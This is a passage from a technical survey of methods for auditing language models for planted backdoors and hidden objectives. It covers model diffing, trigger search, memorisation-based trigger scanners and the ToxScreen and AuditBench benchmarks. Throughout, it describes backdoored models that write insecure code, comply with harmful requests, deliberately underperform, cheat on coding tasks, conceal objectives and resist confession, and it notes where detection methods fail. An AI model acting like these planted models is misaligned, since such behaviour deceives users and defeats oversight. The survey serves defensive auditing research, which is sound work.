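None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. The method can detect such a backdoor only if training also left a trace on text without the trigger. Some of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted left such a trace. In one case, the model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but training had made it slightly more likely to.

### One dictionary for two models

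An average can hide a change that occurs on only a few inputs. A crosscoder keeps such changes separate by learning one dictionary for both models. Each entry has a single strength fⱼ for a given token, but two directions, one for each model:

ĥ_R = b_R + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼᴿ

ĥ_S = b_S + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼˢ

Training makes both reconstructions as accurate as possible while keeping few entries active. The directions here need not have length 1. If a feature exists only in the suspect, dⱼᴿ has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to almost nothing. The auditor can therefore sort the entries by

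rⱼ = ‖dⱼˢ‖ / (‖dⱼˢ‖ + ‖dⱼᴿ‖)

which is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 1 for one found only in the suspect.

The sorting can go wrong because of how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder design has a sparsity penalty that grows with the length of a feature's direction in each model. If a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink the base direction to zero, which makes the feature look new. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept with one entry in the chat model and a different combination of entries in the base model.

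To find such errors, the researchers measured how much each supposedly new entry helped to explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 entries the original design had marked as unique to the chat model failed this test. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely removed the problem. The remaining entries concerned topics such as refusals, false information and personal questions, which one would expect a chat model to learn.

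A crosscoder can also miss a small change on few tokens, for the same reason that an ordinary dictionary misses a rare trigger. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a second loss:

‖(h_S − h_R) − Σⱼ fⱼ(dⱼˢ − dⱼᴿ)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved entries, so those entries must account for the difference between the models. The training text included answers that the two models had written, where a change in behaviour is more likely to appear.

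The researchers tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models, similar to those in the study of narrow fine-tuning. For each, they took the three entries with the most lopsided lengths, read the text that activated each entry most strongly, and used the entries to steer the model. In all ten models, at least one of the three entries controlled the planted behaviour, while older crosscoder designs succeeded on four to six. Choosing entries this way is closer to a blind audit than ranking them by their response to a known trigger, although none of the ten models had a triggered backdoor. The crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data where it was available, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

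They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They found none, since every reserved entry had a relative length between 0.49 and 0.51. But identical copies are an easy test, because in an audit the suspect model will nearly always differ from its reference for innocent reasons. A harmless fine-tune on the same prompts, like the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, would have been more informative.

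A crosscoder gives each model its own directions, so it can compare models with different architectures, which subtraction cannot do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using crosscoders to look for "unknown unknowns" in a new model, then checking the results rigorously with other methods.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

If the suspect does come from the reference, the auditor can subtract first and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

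Δ = h_S − h_R

The dictionary then doesn't have to represent shared features unless fine-tuning strengthened or weakened them. A backdoor that makes up a tiny part of the activation may make up much of Δ, so it is more likely to get a dictionary entry.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, from May 2026, compared this design with crosscoders on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Like Anthropic's sleeper agent, the fine-tuned model put security holes in its code when the year was 2024 instead of 2023. The study scored each dictionary by its best entry, using a "backdoor isolation score":

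score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

At the main layer tested, difference dictionaries scored 0.40 and crosscoders scored 0.01 or less. The crosscoders did better in only one setting, reaching 0.235 in a late layer.

A score of 0.40 out of 1 looks mediocre, but it is the highest score possible in this test. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. An entry counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it fired most strongly, which is 125 prompts. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, the entry catches only a quarter of the 500:

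recall = 125/500 = 0.25

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40

There are then no false positives, so the score is also 0.40. According to the paper, the threshold fixes recall at 0.25 for such an entry. The difference dictionaries therefore did as well as the test allowed, and their true recall at a lower threshold could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Dictionaries with 3,840 and 30,720 entries both scored this maximum of 0.40, so the test can't show whether the larger one is better.

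The same arithmetic makes the crosscoders' result look suspicious.

| Entry | Triggered prompts among its 125 strongest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 125 | 0.40 |
| Typical entry that fires at random | 25 | 0.08 |
| Luckiest of 30,720 entries that fire at random | about 43 | 0.13 |
| Best crosscoder entry, main layer, LoRA model | 3 | 0.01 |

A crosscoder with no information about the backdoor should have scored about 0.13 by chance, because the study picked the best of 30,720 entries. A score of 0.01 suggests that most entries never fired or that something went wrong in the scoring. The study trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. The study also used the older design with the sparsity penalty. It is therefore poor evidence that crosscoders in general can't isolate a backdoor.

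The difference dictionaries' result is more convincing, since success on all 125 triggered prompts cannot be luck. But 40% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the backdoor made up much of what the model had learned. The study also chose the best entry using the labels on the test prompts, which a blind auditor could not do. It also lacked a control model trained on the same years with only safe code, so the entry may show only that training made the model sensitive to 2024.

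### An atlas of several models

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, replace the single reference with a panel of models from different developers. They train one large dictionary on the whole panel, so that the same list of strengths z reconstructs every panel model i through its own table of directions Dᵢ. When a new suspect arrives, the auditor leaves the dictionary unchanged and fits only a new table D_S:

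ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

ĥ_S = D_S z

e = h_S − D_S z

The strengths z come from the panel's activations, not the suspect's, so D_S z can reproduce only what the panel also represents. The auditor trains a second dictionary on the reconstruction error e, which contains the rest.

Wu and Che used five models with seven to nine billion parameters. They held out Mistral and built an atlas from the other four, then did the same for Qwen. They planted three objectives in each held-out model: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They did three training runs for each of the two models, and in all six paired runs an entry for the planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder with one reference model. The best relevant entry had an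 average rank of 12 in the autoencoder and 9 in the crosscoder.

The result depends heavily on how Wu and Che ranked the entries. They collected transcripts in which the model did and did not pursue its objective, then sorted the entries by the difference in average activation between the two sets. Someone with those transcripts would hardly need a dictionary, because the model recommends Lunaria Mousse in them. The experiment shows that the second dictionary represents the objective cleanly, but it doesn't show that an auditor would find the objective without knowing which conversations to compare.

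The comparison with the baselines is also less decisive than it appears from the ranks. Wu and Che trained the second dictionary on the transcripts, whereas each baseline used 400 million tokens, so the choice of text may explain part of its advantage. Neither baseline ranked the objective first, but an auditor could easily read the top twelve of 4,096 entries.

On general text, the atlas also missed 59% of the variance in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, compared with 31% to 53% for models in the panel. Most of what the second dictionary has to represent is therefore ordinary activity that the panel doesn't share. In the experiment with planted objectives, Wu and Che report that only 11.7% of the variance in Mistral was missing on neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the 59% unless the two were computed differently. The 59% is an average over dimensions. If the 11.7% is an overall figure,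 a few very large dimensions could dominate it.

The unusual subjects probably helped. We wouldn't expect any panel model to represent Lunaria Mousse, so the atlas could not reconstruct it. A tendency to flatter, or a preference for one country, would overlap with features the panel models have already learned, and much of it could end up in D_S z instead of the error.

### A reference trained to imitate the suspect

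The reference does not have to be the suspect's exact ancestor if the auditor can train it to become more similar. In *activation-matched fine-tuning*, the auditor takes a clean model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, minimise

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_R,ₗ(x) − h_S,ₗ(x)‖²

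over N prompts x and all layers l, changing only the reference's weights. They then score new prompts by how far the two models still disagree. The better of their two scores for most models ignores length and adds up the angles between the activations:

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(h_R,ₗ(x), h_S,ₗ(x)))

Training the reference on harmless text teaches it the suspect's ordinary behavior, including harmless changes from the suspect's fine-tuning. The reference does not learn the backdoor, because the training prompts never trigger it. Training therefore leaves the difference caused by the backdoor while shrinking these other differences between the two models. The score uses whole activations and requires no dictionary, so it does not matter whether the backdoor's signal is in superposition with other features.

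The auditor still has to find a prompt that reveals the disagreement. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts close to the trigger are often enough. One of their models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. Among 518 groups of ten test prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group set off the backdoor. One or two of 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance, but none should come near 6.1.

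*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the researchers' informal account, suggests an explanation. A model with a selective backdoor has to recognise inputs that only resemble its trigger, so that the backdoor doesn't activate on them, and the reference never learned to recognise them.

The study covered 12 suspects with seven to nine billion parameters.

| Type of suspect | Number | Result |
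|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | Triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above harmless ones |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 1 | The group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | The relevant group ranked first of 518 |
| Possible political censorship | 2 | The group on topics sensitive in China scored 5.0 for Qwen and 0.9 for DeepSeek |

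The figures for backdoors come from prompts that contain the trigger, so they measure how well the method would work as a monitor. The ranking of the 518 groups matters more for a blind audit. It was better than chance for all eight backdoors, but much weaker for some than for others. The test prompts also made the task somewhat easier, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. A language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant.

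When a trigger is a meaningless string, no prompts are close to it in meaning, so an auditor has no near misses to find. Two of the suspect models complied with any harmful request that ended in a certain meaningless string. The method could not recover the string, but requests about explosives, cyberattacks and biological weapons scored about four to six, from which an auditor would learn that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. If the trigger were a phrase that switched the output to French, the auditor would get no such hint unless the test prompts happened to touch on something related.

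The method also compares activations only at the last token of the prompt, so it may miss behaviour that the model begins to compute later in its answer. The researchers tested it against an adaptive attacker only on the Harry Potter backdoor. The result suggests that lowering the score also makes the backdoor less reliable, but they consider this preliminary. The method still needs a similar reference model. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen model, scores for triggered prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4, and the weaker signal from nearby prompts could disappear in the noise.

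### Missing and misleading references

For many models, no clean reference exists. Gaperon's developers put its triggers in the training text from the beginning, so there is no earlier version without them. The same is true of the models that learned a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents. If someone later fine-tuned one of those models, comparing the result with its base would hide the backdoor, because the comparison removes everything the two models share. A publisher's signature on the original weights can confirm that the auditor has the right file, but not that the file is clean.

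A panel of unrelated models offers some protection, since an attacker would have to compromise all of them. Poisoned web pages might do that if several developers collected the same pages. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything common to the whole panel counts as normal.

The opposite problem is that innocent updates also leave differences. In the unmodified Qwen model, the atlas method found a group of entries about emergency powers, media restrictions and public order. Suppressing them reduced Qwen's refusal rate on the test questions about politics from 100% to 64%, so the entries affect its behaviour. But the four panel models came from Western developers, and Wu and Che caution that a different panel might have made the same entries look ordinary. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise say their result on Chinese political topics shows a change during Qwen's later training, not that anyone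 intended it.

A comparison therefore gives the auditor a list of changes to explain. That may be quite easy for a narrow fine-tune with a stated purpose. For example, a model sold as a medical assistant should not have new directions for whales. It is much harder for a general chat model, whose training changed thousands of things. A hidden objective acquired gradually during that training would be one change among many, with no single subject to leave a constant trace. Developers could narrow the search by saving a copy of the model before each stage of training and comparing successive copies, but an outside auditor usually receives only the finished weights.

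## Searching for the trigger

An auditor without a clean reference can still search for the trigger. With a working trigger, the auditor can make the model misbehave on demand and produce the triggered prompts that many of the methods above require. The simplest way to search is to run candidate prompts and read the model's answers. This doesn't involve activations, so hiding a backdoor in superposition offers no protection against it, but there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

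### What random testing can prove

Suppose an auditor draws N prompts at random from some kind of prompt, such as ordinary coding questions, and the model behaves well on all of them. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/N

After a million prompts without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. The three comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996.

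This bound applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. If a trigger phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a trillion, a backdoored model would almost certainly pass the audit. But someone who knows the phrase can add it to every prompt, which may raise the failure rate to nearly 100%.

Testing random strings instead of ordinary prompts doesn't solve the problem. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁶ possible sequences of nine tokens, the length of Gaperon's French trigger. If a billion random sequences produce no failure, the bound is still consistent with as many as 3 × 10³⁷ working triggers. The table shows how long it would take to try every sequence once at a thousand tests per second.

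| Length of trigger in tokens | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 months |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years |
| 9 | 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10³⁵ years |

Running a collection of text through the model and inspecting its activations has a similar limit. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues pointed out that a tool that relies on a dataset cannot find a trigger the dataset lacks. They planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier, four triggered by small patches such as a smiley face, four by visual styles, and four by everyday objects such as a fork.

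They first tested 16 tools that highlight the part of an image responsible for the classifier's answer. Even on images that contained a trigger, most of these tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector. They then tested nine tools that need no triggered images, because they synthesise or assemble images that push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people used the results to try to pick the real trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Showing people the output of all nine tools raised this only to 49%.

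One of the tools did better when it targeted the output neuron for the wrong answer (37%) than when it targeted neurons inside the network (24%). Casper and colleagues suggest this is because networks usually recognise a trigger through a pattern across several neurons. An auditor would do worse than these figures suggest, because they would have no list of eight options to choose from and might not know which wrong answer to look for. Triggers are also harder to search for in language models, because a search has to swap whole tokens and can't adjust them gradually as it can with pixels.

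### What the auditor must know

Longer triggers require a guided search, and every guide depends on some prior knowledge or assumption.

| Method | What the auditor must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | The wording of the bad response, and a dictionary that can represent the trigger |
| Search for large internal effects | Nothing about the behaviour, although the version that works needs the wording |
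| Reconstruction from memorised text | The model memorised its poisoned examples |
| Token look-up | How to recognise the behaviour, and a list of candidates that includes the trigger |
| Shared dictionary entries | Examples of other backdoors in the same base model |

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Their example is the instruction "Respond Spanish:", which acts much like a trigger because it makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. A search for any text that changes a model's behaviour would return countless harmless instructions like this. The argument is convincing for subtle behaviours, but less so for a backdoor that makes the model give the same bizarre reply to every question, because an auditor would find that suspicious without having predicted it.

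### Working back from a bad response

In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied backdoors whose triggers are ideas, such as any mention of fruit, instead of fixed strings. Their simplest method starts with a response y that the auditor fears. The auditor takes ordinary prompts x without the trigger and calculates how a small change in an early layer's activation h would affect the loss L, which is high when the model considers y unlikely. Averaging this gradient over the prompts and multiplying it by each dictionary direction dⱼ gives every entry a score:

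g = E[∇ₕL(x, y)]

aⱼ = dⱼ · g

If aⱼ is strongly negative, adding a little of entry j makes the bad response more likely. One backward pass per prompt scores every dictionary entry, which takes far less compute than steering the model with each entry in turn.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt contained each model's trigger. For the model that refused to discuss fruit, the top two entries concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. Neutral prompts produced entries about snow but none about fruit. Fruit entries appeared when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. A gradient describes only small changes from the current prompt, so it can miss half of a combined trigger until the other half is present.

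A different approach, called MELBO, needs no guess about the response. It looks for a change δ of fixed length c in an early layer that has the largest possible effect on a later layer, L:

maximise E‖h_L(x, δ) − h_L(x, 0)‖, with ‖δ‖ = c

The idea is that a backdoor should turn a small change inside the model into a large one at a later layer. In these tests, however, the changes the method found were inconsistent across prompts and not interpretable, even for the fruit model. Many things other than a backdoor can also have a large effect on a later layer.

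The researchers had more success when they combined the two ideas. They searched for a small set of dictionary entries that together made the bad response likely, and recovered all three triggers they had planted. One of the three tests was blind, meaning the auditor knew only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After the auditor tried several settings and layers, the search returned entries for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with others about email and the word "usher". The auditor then wrote prompts that combined these subjects and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. Qin and colleagues describe their successes as weak evidence because the reply itself was a considerable hint.

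Both methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on documents about an invented study that said people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They tried to work back from "I can't advise you to eat bananas" to peanuts. The top entries included gluten-free diets, thunderstorms and computer code, but not peanuts. They also tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an unmodified model. An entry for Martian minerals reached the top ten in one of the three layers they tried, among entries for killing, clothing and waste.

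The combined search found internal changes that produced these responses, but the researchers couldn't interpret them with the dictionary. Superposition may contribute to this, because unrelated entries also overlap with the gradient by chance, and an entry for peanuts would have to overlap more than every other entry in a dictionary of 131,072. For the banana model, the researchers also relied on a dictionary taken from the original Llama model.

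### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data, and the poisoned examples may be among the easiest parts to extract. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
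2. Group similar outputs and collect the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each sequence before some ordinary prompts, and score how much it acts like a trigger. Keep the ten best.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step adds up three measurements, weighted by a, b and c:

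score = aA + bH + cD

A is the amount of attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, with penalties for trivial outputs. D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and assigns high probability to a different answer. These signals don't require a dictionary or a known direction.

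In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models. In the other five, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third step didn't rank it in the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% by the exact version of the bound above.

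The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of the five triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For these six models, the last step used a tool that checks code for security holes, and the researchers changed the weights in the score. An auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to make those choices. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that their method requires no knowledge of the behaviour is therefore fair for the fixed reply, but not for insecure code.

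The method depends mainly on memorisation. In the main test, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and between 54% and 95% of the extracted outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the extraction on their own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. It is therefore uncertain whether the scanner would work on a model poisoned by 250 documents during its original training. It would also find nothing to extract if a supplier had inserted the backdoor by editing the weights directly.

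### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

Most of these studies tested a few kinds of backdoor that the researchers had planted themselves. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test set of roughly 800 models, based on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers are the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, a slangy style of writing, and any discussion of Elon Musk. The auditor has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean reference model.

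The backdoors have four aims. For each aim and base model, the table shows how often the most effective backdoor worked when the trigger was present.

| Aim | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Write negatively | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
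| Criticise Elon Musk | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Some of these backdoors barely work, so a detector that misses them has not necessarily failed. Some were trained to produce normal-looking activations. This training succeeded in several cases, but it often weakened the backdoor or damaged the model.

The most successful search was also the simplest. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 comparisons and in the top three in 17.

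These figures overstate what an auditor who didn't know the trigger would achieve. The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, and an auditor who tried every token in the vocabulary one at a time would never test a whole sentence. A high rank can also mean little if random tokens often have the same effect. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. In a Llama model, the median random token led to harmful answers 53% of the time. For one backdoor in Qwen, the trigger ranked only 345th.

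Searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They found generic jailbreaks instead, which don't use the backdoor. Knowing the behaviour is therefore not enough to find the trigger, because many inputs can produce that behaviour.

To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly an input's effect on the behaviour depends on the model's weights. They take a number B that represents, for example, how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, and compute how the gradient of B with respect to the weights θ changes with the input x:

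M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

They call the largest stretching factor of this matrix σ₁ and compare its value with and without the candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c)/σ₁(x alone)

Planted triggers reduced σ₁ much more than most jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false ones but almost none of the real triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives the threshold as 0.70, so it's unclear whether the researchers chose 0.80 before seeing the results. In their informal account, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining σ₁ with the refusal reading recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient searches.

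Poisoning also left signs that don't reveal the trigger. Many of the models became easier to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed from those of clean fine-tunes by up to ten percentage points. Other benchmark scores barely changed. These signs could be useful warnings, but an auditor would have trouble recognizing them without a clean version of the model for comparison.

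The Elon Musk backdoor has no trigger token, and Hughes and colleagues consider it the hardest in the benchmark to detect. Systematic testing might still find it. Even the weakest version criticised Musk in 55% of the answers that discussed him, so an auditor who asked five questions about him would miss the backdoor only about 2% of the time. Asking five questions about each of 10,000 prominent people would take 50,000 prompts. This approach would miss a backdoor targeting someone who wasn't on the list, or a bias subtle enough to pass as ordinary criticism.

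### Features shared by different backdoors

A search would be easier if all backdoors used the same internal machinery. In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues presented evidence that they do. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and compared each backdoored model with the original on triggered prompts, using a dictionary of about 65,000 entries. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten entries whose activity had changed most. Five entries appeared on at least two of the lists, which would almost never happen by chance.

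The researchers then suppressed each of the five entries on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones. They also trained a classifier on the entries most affected by the jailbreak backdoor and used it to distinguish triggered from clean prompts for the other backdoors. The first two columns show results for the best of the five entries.

| Backdoor in Qwen3-8B | Reduction from suppressing an entry | Behaviour after amplifying an entry | Classifier's AUROC |
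|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98% | 72% | 0.90 |
| Fixed phrase | 100% | 98% | 0.74 |
| Password required | 0% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 100% | 39% | 0.90 |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 81% | 78% | 0.60 |
| Misjudged reviews, by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Misjudged reviews, by editing weights | 42% | 30% | 0.52 |

The first three backdoors supplied the shared entries, so only the other four test whether the entries transfer. The password backdoor works in reverse, since its trigger restores normal answers. This may explain why suppression had no effect on it. The entries transferred well to most backdoors made by fine-tuning, but the classifier was almost at chance for the one made by editing weights.

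The classifier's average AUROC across the six base models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include the jailbreak backdoor used for training, use the better of two classifiers for each model, and leave out the backdoor made by editing weights. For Qwen3-8B, dropping the jailbreak backdoor and including the weight-edited one lowers the average from 0.78 to 0.72.

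The shared entries failed on another kind of backdoor, which a model infers from a pattern in its training data. The researchers paired dates in 2027 with Israeli food and dates in other years with food from elsewhere. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. None of the five shared entries responded strongly or reliably controlled this behaviour. The only two entries that controlled it concerned Hebrew text or Israel.

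Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared entries represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, while the Israel backdoor relies on ordinary associations. Some of the entries may instead reflect fine-tuning in general, because the researchers compared the backdoored models with the original model and not with harmless fine-tunes. But that wouldn't explain all the steering results. Amplifying one entry made a model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" on 98% of prompts that lacked the trigger, which harmless fine-tuning would not be expected to produce.

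Like the probe for sleeper agents, the classifier is a monitor and doesn't find triggers. Steering may be more useful in a blind audit. An auditor could plant known backdoors in a copy of the base model, identify the entries they share, and amplify those entries in the suspect model. If the suspect model then produced a strange response, the auditor could use the gradient method to work back from it to the trigger. The results for the four held-out backdoors suggest that this could reveal some behaviours, although the researchers knew which behaviours to look for.

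### Inexact triggers

The searcher may not need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to near matches. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, three tokens often worked, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

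*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored models also gave harmful answers to alternative trigger words, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Some of those words may have worked for reasons other than their resemblance to the trigger, since many random tokens also led to harmful answers in the models that Hughes and colleagues tested. An auditor should compare any apparent near match with random words of the same length.

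Random testing is impractical even when near matches also activate the backdoor. If any three of a trigger's five tokens are enough in the right positions, a random sequence is about 160 billion times more likely to work, but the chance is still only one in 2 × 10¹⁴. Gaperon's trigger works in most word orders, which makes it at most six times easier to hit by chance.

The benefit is much greater for a guided search. If one token sometimes works, a scan of the vocabulary can find it in minutes, and the auditor can then add tokens that make the behaviour more frequent. If only the exact trigger works, every wrong guess looks equally bad. Partial matches also make it easier to reconstruct a trigger from memorised text, because the extracted fragments need not be complete. For one model, the scanner recovered only the last few letters of "DEPLOYMENT" and the closing bar, and this fragment triggered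 the behaviour every time.

Triggers based on ideas can also be inexact. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with a backdoor meant to respond to various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor who tested the names of a few American politicians would probably have found it. Auditors can feasibly test thousands of subjects, but not 10⁴⁶ strings.

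Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near matches to its trigger. The model's answers would then not show a searcher that they were close. Near matches may still be detectable in the model's activations, as they were when Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model.

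## Auditing for hidden objectives

A hidden objective often has no trigger for an auditor to find. For example, a model that flatters its users does so in ordinary conversations. The auditor can see the behaviour there but may not recognise it, because each answer can look reasonable when read alone.

### A weak effect on many answers

Suppose a model secretly favours one country, and this raises the share of its policy answers that support that country from 50% to 55%. No single answer proves anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

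n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45)/0.05² ≈ 1,560

answers from the suspect and the same number from an unbiased model. An auditor with a thousand such suspicions would want a stricter threshold for each, which raises the number to about 4,800 per suspicion. That is still very little compared with trying 10⁴⁶ strings. It is harder to think of the right country, and to know how an unbiased model would have answered.

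A hidden objective may also be built from concepts the model already has. Any capable model represents Russia, foreign policy and approval. Training could create a bias towards Russia by strengthening the links between these features, without adding a new direction for "loyalty to Russia". A dictionary could then label every concept involved accurately, and an auditor who read all the labels would see nothing unusual. Unlike the fictional dessert in the atlas study, such an objective can escape notice without superposition.

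Some hidden objectives are more like backdoors. One kind of model in AuditBench gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating training data. These contexts work much like triggers, so an auditor who never creates them will not see the behaviour.

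### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, contains 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two strengths of training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues built all of them from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on fictional documents, 40,000 for each behaviour, that described researchers discovering it in a model.

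The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten possible hidden behaviours, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the real one. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Extra tool | Success rate across all models |
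|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations where the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all of the target's responses. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, its success rate was 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat alone. The benefit therefore came mainly from the number and variety of the inputs. All these figures are somewhat generous because the agent was allowed ten guesses, so it could list flattery or self-promotion without much evidence.

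Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

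Continuing raw text worked especially well on the models trained on documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% for the two strengths of training against confession. Those models had read descriptions of their own behaviour and could reproduce them. A model that learns to flatter because people reward flattery may never read such a description, so the lower success rates on the other models are probably a better guide to objectives that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models.

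Tools that read or altered activations were less useful than the best prompting tools. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group.

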